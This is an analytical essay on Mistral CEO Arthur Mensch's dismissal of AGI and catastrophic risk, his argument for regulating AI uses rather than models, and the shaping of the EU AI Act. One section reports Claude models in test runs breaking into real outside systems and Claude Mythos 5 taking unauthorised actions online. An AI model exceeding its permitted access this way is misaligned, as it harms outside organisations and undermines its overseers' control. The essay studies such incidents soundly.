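# Arthur Mensch's rejection of AGI and existential risk as grounds for regulating AI

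## What did Arthur Mensch say about AGI and catastrophic risk?

Arthur Mensch is a French machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains large language models. Since 2024 he has told interviewers that artificial general intelligence is a quasi-religious idea, that warnings of AI catastrophe lack evidence, and that the law should regulate how AI is used rather than the underlying models. Many of the people he disagrees with run larger American rivals, especially OpenAI and Anthropic.

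Mensch has a doctorate in machine learning and functional magnetic resonance imaging, as he explained in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*. He worked at France's National Center for Scientific Research and then at the Paris laboratory of DeepMind, Google's AI research company. On 28 April 2023 he founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. In May 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that their time at the big American firms had convinced all three that an oligopoly was forming, and that they started the company to counter it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

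Mistral gives some of its models away and sells others. The free ones are open-weight, which means anyone may download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. Mensch usually calls them "open source". The company earns its money by hosting models for customers, installing its software on clients' own computers, and building applications for large companies and public bodies, including BNP Paribas, Stellantis and the French state's digital directorate. In May 2026 Mensch said it had 1,000 staff and was valued at 12 billion euros. It raised another 3 billion in September, according to Soufi (2026), in *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA*.

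Much of the dispute depends on how terms are defined. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though some people use the term for a machine that is better than everyone at all of it. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk covers a wider range of very large harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems, including harms that most of humanity would survive. Someone can reject the idea of AGI and still worry about catastrophe, because a model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen need not be good at most cognitive work.

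### The interviews of 2024

Mensch stated his view of AGI most bluntly in a New York Times interview of 12 April 2024. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said. He added that he did not believe in God and was "a strong atheist", and concluded, "So I don't believe in AGI." The passage is missing from the syndicated copy of the interview, but Hogg (2024) quotes it in full in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*. Hogg contrasted it with other forecasts at the time. Elon Musk had just guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, where Mensch used to work, thought AGI was only a few years off.

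In the rest of the interview, available in DT Next's *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US*, Mensch said that Silicon Valley's "very religious" fascination with AGI made him uncomfortable. He also spoke of "a fear-mongering lobby", in which he included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, when discussing the release of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their own models closed, arguing that bad actors could use open ones to spread disinformation or even build destructive weapons. Mensch replied that big companies were using such fears to win rules that would squash their rivals. His remark about the lobby was therefore a response to a claim about misuse, which does not depend on AGI.

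Mensch thought the biggest danger was a revolution in the workplace that would eliminate some jobs, create others and force people to retrain. He expected it to happen in about two years, faster than earlier technological revolutions. He also thought American AI companies' influence over other cultures was a more imminent threat than AGI. "These models are producing content and shaping our cultural understanding of the world," he said, adding that French and American values differ "in subtle but important ways".

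Mensch expanded on that last point on 22 May 2024 before the economic affairs committee of the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament. In the translated extracts in French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, he argues that a model which generates content always reflects somebody's selection of values and biases, and that if four companies own the models, those four make the selection. Mistral's answer was to give developers the model so they could build in the values they chose.

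Mensch gave his fullest reasoning about catastrophe that year in a public conversation with the investor Elad Gil, which Gil published as *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. Mensch complained that people were merging very different debates. One was about existential risk, which he called "ill defined" and short of scientific evidence. Another was about national security and the use of language models to make bioweapons, which he said also lacked evidence. He thought attention should go to the more ordinary questions of how a company controls what a deployed model will say, how it handles bias, and how it tests a product before people rely on it.

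Mensch did call voice imitation and deepfakes "very concerning", and said Mistral had stayed out of them for that reason. But he told Gil that generating text "is never an enabler of very harmful behavior", and that the difficulty with misinformation was spreading it, not writing it. That "never" is a strong claim, because the bioweapon worry he had just mentioned is about instructions, which are text.

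Mensch made his most categorical statements in an interview with TIME, held in May 2024 and published in August. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he said, adding that he saw only benefits. The interviewer asked whether he could imagine a capability in a new model that would lead him to offer it only through an API, which lets customers use a model without having a copy, or not to deploy it at all. "Not in the foreseeable future," Mensch answered. He said that Mistral's models had "predictable capabilities" and that open source had proved the safest way to govern software in fields such as operating systems and cybersecurity. He considered a language model no different in kind from a programming language.

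By then, Mistral was offering its most capable models only through an API. Mensch said this was for revenue, since the open models attracted developers and the premium ones brought in money. He was therefore willing to withhold a model for commercial reasons, but he denied that danger would give him a reason to do so.

### Four claims in one

Taken together, these remarks sound like a single position. They contain at least four claims, and Mensch gave them very different amounts of support.

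Mensch said outright that AGI is a confused or quasi-religious idea, but he hardly argued for it. His line about God works as an argument only if AGI would have to be a god, which the usual definition doesn't require. An atheist has no special reason to doubt that a machine could do an accountant's job. A more charitable reading, and probably the right one, is that he was describing a mood among technology executives and enjoying himself a little. Even if that mood is religious, the forecast attached to it could still be correct.

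It is harder to tell whether Mensch thinks AGI will never arrive. "I don't believe in AGI" might mean that the concept is empty or that AGI will never exist. Hogg took it in the second sense. Yet when Gil asked how soon models would be better than humans at most white-collar tasks, Mensch said that it depended on the task, that models were already better at a few, and that he expected the change "to unfold pretty quickly". He said things would look very different within three years, especially if someone found a way to make AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools) reliable. He gave no technical reason for progress to stop. He told Gil that bigger models and more data were the one proven way to improve reasoning, and that he expected the scaling to continue. He doubted that predicting the next word would be enough for physics or pure mathematics, but he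 thought models might get there by working with simulators, and added that he was no expert. The closest he came to describing a ceiling was a remark to TIME about "saturation of performance", which he offered as the reason Mistral had been able to catch up.

The claim that AGI is not coming is a shaky inference. Mensch rejects AGI in the sense of an all-knowing machine, but in his forecast for 2027 he came fairly close to predicting a machine that does most office work as well as people do.

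The third claim is that catastrophic risk is not real. Mensch made the strongest version of it to TIME, saying "I don't see any risk", although he was speaking of open release and not of AI in general. To Gil he made the weaker complaint that definitions were vague and the evidence thin. Only the weaker version comes with an argument, and that argument does not support the stronger one. Lack of evidence for a danger is a reason to doubt confident predictions of it, but it does not show that the danger is absent, especially where the capabilities are new and few people have tested them. The complaint about definitions also applies more to existential risk than to bioweapons, because researchers can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen.

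The fourth claim, that the law should leave models alone and regulate what people build with them, is the one he both stated and argued for at length, and it is logically independent of the other three. A legislator could expect AGI within five years and still prefer rules on uses because they thought rules on models would be unworkable. Another could find AGI talk absurd and still want model-level testing because of bioweapons or the biases Mensch himself worried about. The case for regulating uses therefore doesn't depend on whether his remark about God is silly or shrewd.

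### What he kept and what shifted by late 2026

His dismissal of extreme risk has barely moved. His account of the real risks has moved quite a lot.

*Mistral AI CEO says AI's biggest threat is people getting lazy* (2025) reports that Mensch dismissed the idea of huge cuts to white-collar work in a June 2025 interview with The Times of London. He said the biggest risk was "deskilling", meaning that people stop learning once a machine does the work for them, and that the remedy was to keep them actively reviewing its output. Eleven months later, he told the Assemblée nationale that some occupations were almost disappearing, that unemployment might rise in certain fields, and that value was shifting from labour to capital, most of it held outside Europe. He said that these changes, combined with competition for electricity and a rapidly growing trade deficit, made the situation "explosive",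 even "revolutionary". He also said that Mistral's engineers no longer wrote code themselves but described what they wanted to agents that wrote it, and he estimated that the company's productivity had doubled in six months.

Mensch told the deputies that Mistral was spending the equivalent of a tenth of its payroll on AI, and that he expected all of Europe to do the same within three to four years. He said meeting that demand would take about 400 gigawatts of computing and cost roughly 20 trillion. This forecast is odd for someone who does not believe in AGI, unless the term means something godlike.

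Mensch's main concern is who owns AI. In January 2026 he told students at his old school that the job was to "transform megawatts into intelligence" (École Polytechnique, *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother*, 2026). By May he was asking the deputies to think of intelligence as a natural resource, like energy, and warning that France would become a vassal state without its own supply. He had raised the same concern in 2024 interviews as "strategic dependency", but the stakes he describes now are much higher. He now describes AI as powerful enough to determine which countries are free to act.

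Mensch made his sharpest statement on extreme risk at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said that "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away. A few weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI, including its use to create biological weapons. Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about these warnings on 20 February, in an interview published as *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. "These are mostly distraction tactics," he said. "Those extreme risks are still science fiction." He said the real near-term risk was "massive influence on how people think and how they vote", through assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok,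 and that the people warning of extreme risks owned the tools.

By saying "still" rather than "never" in that answer, he left open the possibility that the fiction would come true. The danger he now put first also came largely from text, which in 2024 he had said could never enable very harmful behaviour. He could reconcile the two positions by pointing to distribution, which he had called the bottleneck for misinformation in 2024, since an assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult already has it. On that reading, the threat comes from a few firms controlling the channel, which fits what he has said about oligopoly. It also means that language models can cause more kinds of serious harm than he had acknowledged two years before.

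Mensch has made a further concession about agents. He told the Assemblée nationale that there was a real safety issue once models could run code and take irreversible actions, and that Mistral had a team working on it. He went further in a September 2026 interview with the American broadcaster CNBC, reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026). He called the American safety debate a cover for his competitors' negligence, but he also said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. This is a real change from the "predictable capabilities" of 2024. An operator can know roughly how capable a model is without knowing what it will do on a given occasion with access to a company's network. When an agent does something unexpected and its operators have to contain it, that is a small case of the loss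 of control that his opponents fear on a large scale. Mensch treats it as an engineering problem to be solved with monitoring software, which Mistral provides to its business customers.

On 8 October 2026, two days after Mistral launched its Large 4 model, Mensch said on France Inter that the company was only months from catching up with the American giants, and he again played down the apocalyptic dangers of AI, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Large 4 has a trillion parameters. On 29 October, Mistral put its weights online for anyone to download, as Lausson (2026) reports in *Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts*.

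## Why did he want rules for uses and not for models, and does the argument hold?

Mensch set out his argument in the autumn of 2023. European negotiators were then deciding whether the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, should place duties on companies that train general-purpose models as well as on companies that build products with them. People then usually called such models foundation models. The central paragraph of his public statement, which Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November, compares them to C, a programming language that underlies much of the world's basic software. Filled out with other things he said that autumn, the argument runs like this:

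1. A model is a tool for making software. Businesses build products on it, much as programmers build products in C.
2. A tool does no harm until somebody uses it, and the same tool can serve good and bad purposes.
3. The law already treats software this way. It bans malware and leaves C alone.
4. Language models are just a more abstract way to program a computer, and "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".
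5. So legislators should regulate products and leave the models alone.

Mensch already had to defend this view in October, soon after Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B. The model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama refused to do. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best way to ensure safety was to make a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what to refuse. In his view, giving those instructions was the job of the application maker, the business that builds a product on the model, and companies like Mistral should supply the tools for it.

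That December, in a conversation republished in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024), he said people were confusing the model with the application. He regarded the model as neutral, "just a mathematical tool", and so saw nothing to gain from regulating it.

In March 2024, Mensch argued on a podcast, Unsupervised Learning's *CEO and Co-Founder of Mistral Arthur Mensch on the Next Frontiers* (2024), that regulating uses would also give companies a reason to make their models safe. According to an automated summary by TubeGraph, he wanted regulators to make application makers verify that their products do the job safely, much as carmakers must put cars through safety tests. Application makers would then prefer models that are easy to control and check, which would put a "second order pressure" on the companies that train them. He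 added that rules on the technology itself favour big firms, which can send "an army of lawyers" to the regulators and standards bodies.

This is a serious proposal because it gives model makers a commercial reason to care about safety without requiring officials to define a safe model. It also leaves testing to people who know what the product is for.

### A medical chatbot under both sets of rules

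Suppose a small company uses a language model trained by another firm to build a chatbot that tells patients whether their symptoms need a doctor. The model has a fault in that it tends to agree with people who play down their symptoms. A man with chest pain tells the chatbot that his pain is probably indigestion, the chatbot agrees, and he stays at home.

Under Mensch's rules, the chatbot company has to show that its product works. It can run thousands of invented consultations, ask doctors to mark the answers, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The model maker could hardly test the product as effectively, because it doesn't know who the patients are or which wrong answers would hurt them. So the chatbot company has a fair chance of finding the fault.

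Repairing it is harder. The company can instruct the model not to defer to patients, or add a filter that sends every mention of chest pain to a nurse. If it has the model's weights, it can also train the model further on corrected examples. These measures may be enough for chest pain. But the company didn't choose the training data, and it may never learn what other situations bring out the same tendency. If it rents the model through an API, the model's owner can also change the model. When the man's family sues, the chatbot company is responsible for the product, and it can recover from the model maker only what their contract allows.

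If rules on models were added, the chatbot company would keep all its existing duties and remain liable for the chatbot. The model maker would also have to test for general faults of this kind before release, tell its customers what it found, and correct what it could. It would be responsible for its own failure to test or to warn. A regulator who saw the same fault in six medical products could go to the one firm able to fix it at the source.

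Rules for models can therefore be added to Mensch's product tests without replacing them, and he objects only to the addition. In the law as passed, the added rules mostly require paperwork. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* counts 31 requirements for developers of foundation models and classes 87% of them as disclosures, only one of which has to be public.

The cost of that paperwork matters because Mensch says regulation favours large firms. In Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), law professor Philipp Hacker cited an estimate that compliance would add about 1% to the cost of developing a fairly advanced model. Mensch's figures from 2026 are similarly small. He told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral, with 1,000 staff, had a team of five handling compliance for data protection, copyright and the AI Act. He called this manageable but tiresome, and said it would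 frighten off someone starting a company. In March 2025 he had called the Act premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state", according to Bertuzzi (2025).

The burden on small firms may weaken his argument. At a press briefing held by the Science Media Center (2024), one speaker argued that compliance costs were typically no problem for start-ups training top models, because training costs so much anyway, but were a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized companies, especially in high-risk areas. The same speaker complained that the AI Act duplicated existing law on medical devices. The chatbot company would face that hurdle, and rules on uses alone would leave it to bear all the compliance costs.

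### Where the comparison with C breaks down

Hacker objects mainly on grounds of efficiency. He writes that "fixing the error in the deployment a thousand times is worse" than fixing it once in the model, and ordinary law and economics puts the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also objected that application makers cannot inspect or repair the models they depend on.

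In reply, Mensch can point to the market pressure he described on the podcast and to open weights, which a customer can inspect and alter. Both replies have some force for the medical chatbot. But market pressure works only if customers can go elsewhere, and Mensch says that an oligopoly is forming. A small health company has little leverage over one of four giant companies. Open weights help more, although a customer who has a model's parameters is still far from understanding why it flatters patients.

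Neither reply deals with deliberate misuse. The market mechanism relies on businesses that want to sell a safe product, but someone who downloads a model to write malware has no regulator to satisfy or customers to lose. Mensch's only answer to that person is step 3, the ban on malware itself, so his case depends on whether a language model really is like the programming language C.

A language model plainly differs from a C compiler in one respect, which is that it can supply knowledge the user lacks. A compiler translates what the programmer has already worked out, so it doesn't help a person who can't write malware. Mistral 7B's bomb instructions were a small example of this difference, since anyone could presumably find such things elsewhere, but the difference grows with the model's ability.

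Mensch's own statements also undermine his claim that models are neutral. He told the French deputies in May 2026 that models have "une certaine politique", a certain policy of their own, and that those which write code may use more or less secure software libraries. He has warned since 2024 that whoever trains a model selects its values. A model with built-in tendencies that pass into every product made with it isn't neutral in the sense his argument needs. He could reply that the remedy for a biased model is a choice of models. That is a good case for competition, but he would have to give up the claim that there is nothing in the model to regulate.

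The law also sometimes regulates a technology before it is put to use. Mensch wrote in the 2023 statement that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," but aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft that will carry them. When discussing Mistral's defence work, he also told the deputies that AI is a dual-use technology and is therefore subject to export controls. Those controls take account of the buyer and the purpose, but they also restrict the supply of a technology before the buyer has used it.

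Open release raises a further problem because, as Hacker points out, anyone who downloads a model can quite easily strip out its safety layers, even by accident. He therefore wanted to prohibit full open release above a certain level of capability and let people use such models only on monitored servers, with access for vetted researchers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that once a developer has released the weights, it can't fix them when somebody discovers a new weakness. Before release, the developer can still hold the model back, which an application maker can't do. Constantin reports that OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for failing to meet its safety standards.

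Bengio concedes that people can abuse closed models too, and in 2024 he thought that releasing the models of the day might well do more good than harm because it let academics study their safety. He asked whether company executives or elected governments should decide when that stops being true. Mensch's argument contains no answer to this question because he assumes that the harm will never outweigh the good.

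Unlike a compiler or a hammer, a model connected to tools can also act. Mensch's best reply, which he has only partly made, is that an agent is an application, because somebody chose to connect a model to tools, passwords and permissions, and that person should answer for it. A medical chatbot that can only write text will not break into a hospital's network, whatever model it runs on. This reply defends much of his argument, but it fails to the extent that the unexpected behaviour comes from training, because every deployer then inherits a hazard that none of them created.

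### The charge of religion

Mensch's line about AGI and God is a separate, weaker argument. Bengio, who chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, doesn't mention Mensch in his essay. He comes closest to addressing the religious charge when he replies to people who compare worry about AGI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

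Bengio answers that the probabilities aren't tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%. He also defines AGI by what it can do, as a system at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, and whether anyone will build such a system doesn't depend on how devoutly people believe in it.

It doesn't follow that Bengio is right. The 5% figure is a collection of hunches, and he says that such polls can't be the only basis for policy. He also wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Someone on Mensch's side could fairly ask what evidence would satisfy him, since nobody can prove that a machine not yet built will be safe. Bengio's point about timing is harder to dismiss. Laws and treaties take years to write, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive,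 so legislators who wait for proof may get it too late to act.

### The evidence of 2026

In 2024 Mensch said that the fear of AI-assisted bioweapons lacked evidence. The best test so far partly supports him. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and their sample was much larger than those of earlier hands-on studies, which had involved ten people or fewer. Models were already beating experts on written biology tests, and the trial tested whether that ability would help beginners do laboratory work. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

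That result supports Mensch's argument, and people who cite the written tests as proof of danger ought to take it seriously. But the models date from mid-2025, and a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. It also tested novices, so it is weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same help. The trial was itself a test of models, and Hong and colleagues learned something useful about the danger without waiting for a harmful product to appear, which is roughly what advocates of model-level testing want.

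The evidence on agents points the other way. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. According to TechSpot, the incidents spanned six runs, about one in 23,500. The models were doing a standard hacking exercise that required them to retrieve hidden information from another machine. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the connection.

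By September Anthropic had found a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. In a separate incident, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

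This evidence has limits, because the models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public versions, and people had told them to hack something. One analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* stressed that none of it would have happened without prompting. Anthropic also warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Mensch could call them failures of containment, and he would be largely right about the misconfigured tests.

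But they show that the comparison with C fails. If a programmer points a C program at the wrong machine, the program doesn't notice signs of the mistake, weigh them and carry on, but Claude did something like that. The bad judgement came from the model, and a better-run test environment would have prevented the damage without changing that judgement.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a broader assessment in October 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. So Mensch may be right that catastrophe is not close. But this reassurance holds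 only while capabilities stay limited, and every frontier company, Mistral included, is spending heavily to increase them.

### What Mensch told the deputies about Mythos

Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model that caused alarm in 2026 because of its ability to find security holes in software. At the hearing on 12 May, the deputy Philippe Latombe asked Mensch whether he had been able to try it and whether it was as powerful as people said.

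Mensch did not say whether he had tried Mythos. He said that one of his American competitors was very good at "marketing de la peur", the marketing of fear. Over the previous six months, he said, every company's models had improved linearly and predictably at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He said that another American company and some Chinese ones had models that did exactly the same thing, and that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities that people had credited Mythos with finding. In June, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop others from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

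He gave the deputies no test results to support his claim about Mistral's models. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because finding a flaw that someone else has already described is much easier than finding it first. A fair comparison would give both models the same unexamined code and count the real flaws and false alarms each one reported.

Even if he was right about all of it, the danger would be no smaller. Anthropic would have exaggerated its lead, and "marketing" might be a reasonable word for that. But an ability to break into computer systems is harder to contain when four or five companies have it than when a single company keeps it under guard. Mensch didn't treat the ability as trivial either. In the same answer, he said that France could not contemplate letting Mythos scan the army's code and needed to control this technology for itself.

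His testimony does support one argument against model rules. If Chinese companies have the same capability, restricting European models would not eliminate it and might deprive defenders of a tool that attackers keep. That is a decent reason to be careful about banning open release, but it does little to justify not testing models. The case against testing is weaker still if progress is as predictable as he says, because a regulator could then prepare for the next step before it arrives.

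It is also awkward for Mistral, because if its models could already do in May what Mensch told the deputies they could, the openly released Large 4 presumably can too, and anyone can now run it unmonitored.

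## How did Mistral lobby on the EU AI Act, and what did the law end up saying?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, members of the European Parliament added duties for companies that train foundation models. Parliament adopted that position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. Mistral was then less than seven weeks old and had not released a model.

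Article 28b of Parliament's text (on EUR-Lex) would have required every developer of a foundation model, before releasing it, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The developer would also have had to check its training data for bias, test the model throughout development, limit its energy use, write documentation for application makers, run a quality management system and enter the model in an EU database. Makers of generative models would have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The rules would have applied regardless of the size of the model or the company, and Parliament expressly included models released under open-source licences.

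### From the open letter to the December deal

The first public reply from business came on 30 June, when more than 150 executives asked the EU to reconsider. Shin (2023) reported in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* that they included the heads of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist. All three of Mistral's founders signed the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*. So did Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a co-founding shareholder and public affairs adviser of Mistral. The list of signatories gives his old government post but not his role at Mistral.

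The signatories complained that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their money. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a body of experts. But they also listed safety testing before the introduction of new models among the "requirements that must be enforced". Philipp Hacker, a law professor who signed the letter, later argued for fixing faults in the model itself, which is consistent with that requirement. The requirement is harder to reconcile with Mensch's statement, less than five months after the letter, that nothing in the behaviour of these models justified changing the rules. People who sign a joint letter don't necessarily agree with every line, but Mensch had signed one that called for mandatory safety testing of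 models.

Mistral had unusually good access for a company of its size. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels, found that Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was founded. According to the group, O initiated the open letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

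President Macron hosted Mistral and another AI start-up, Dust, for dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. This is good evidence that Macron listened to French start-ups, but weaker evidence of Mistral's influence on the AI Act, since Polu ran a different company and didn't identify the announcement in the remark that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes.

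By October, O was saying that, depending on the law's final form, "it could kill Mistral, it could allow Mistral to grow", with many possible outcomes in between, according to an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on*.

Parliament, the member states and the Commission were by then negotiating the law's final text in closed meetings called trilogues. At a technical meeting on 10 November, France and Germany asked for the proposed rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said he would have put the law's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Mensch published his comparison of models with the C language during this crisis, on or just before 16 November.

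Two days later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for self-regulation of foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn. In Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), an anonymous Parliament official said, "This is a declaration of war." Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

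Spain mediated as chair of the member states' side, and in December the negotiators reached a deal after a session of about 36 hours. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that, in the closing hours, they still disagreed strongly about law enforcement.

### What the three governments proposed

Italy, France and Germany's two-page joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), closely follows Mensch's reasoning. The governments wrote that the "inherent risks" came from what people do with AI, not from the technology. They opposed putting "un-tested norms" for foundation models into law.

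The governments still wanted every developer to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. It could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report one another's breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, but they could be introduced if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct themselves. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", presumably meaning that the model card would be mandatory and nearly everything else voluntary.

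The final Act took something from both sides:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Italy, France and Germany, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | One set of duties for all foundation models | One set of commitments, with explicit opposition to two tiers | Baseline duties for all, extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Testing and reducing risk | A duty for every model | A code of conduct, with test results on the model card | A duty only for models with systemic risk |
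| Documentation | For authorities and application makers, plus an EU register | A model card for each model | For authorities and application makers |
| Training data | Bias checks and a public summary of copyrighted material | Nothing specific | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| Open-source models | The same duties | No exemption | No documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
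| Enforcement | Binding law | No sanctions at first | Binding law, with fines |

The governments lost on tiers and enforcement, but the Act is less demanding of Mistral than their paper in one respect. They wanted a model card for every foundation model, with no exception for open source. Under the Act, the maker of an ordinary open model does not have to provide any technical documentation to the authorities.

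### What the Act requires of model makers

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market:

1. Keep technical documentation, including how the company trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
2. Give application makers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties.
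3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of having their work used.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the duties to keep documentation and to inform application makers. To qualify, it must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

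This exemption fits badly with Mensch's own proposal to make application makers responsible for safety, because they are the ones the duty to inform would help. A company building a medical chatbot on an exempt open model gets the weights and some instructions, but this article doesn't entitle it to the fuller account of limitations that the maker of a closed model must supply.

The extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that make these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Open-source models are not exempt from these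 duties. These duties are much closer to what Parliament wanted in June 2023, but they cover far fewer companies.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply, according to the European Commission. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which preserves a little of the three governments' idea. But a company that doesn't sign the code still has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, under a 2026 procedure published on EUR-Lex.

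### Where the threshold falls

*Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model has capabilities that bring systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

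A common rule of thumb gives a model's training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much computation, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion with the same data raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, and the extra duties apply.

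In March 2024 the threshold looked high, and Corporate Europe Observatory believed that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above it. That same month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the threshold would catch far more companies than the EU expected. He guessed that Mistral Large, then new, had already cost more than ten million dollars to train. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros. Clark's prediction held up well, as the research institute Epoch AI later counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold.

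Lexis+ reports an Epoch AI estimate that puts Mistral Large 2, from the summer of 2024, above the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* gives the model's size as 123 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would cross the threshold at about 13.6 trillion training tokens. Mistral therefore seems to have trained a model in the Act's upper tier within about seven months of the December 2023 deal.

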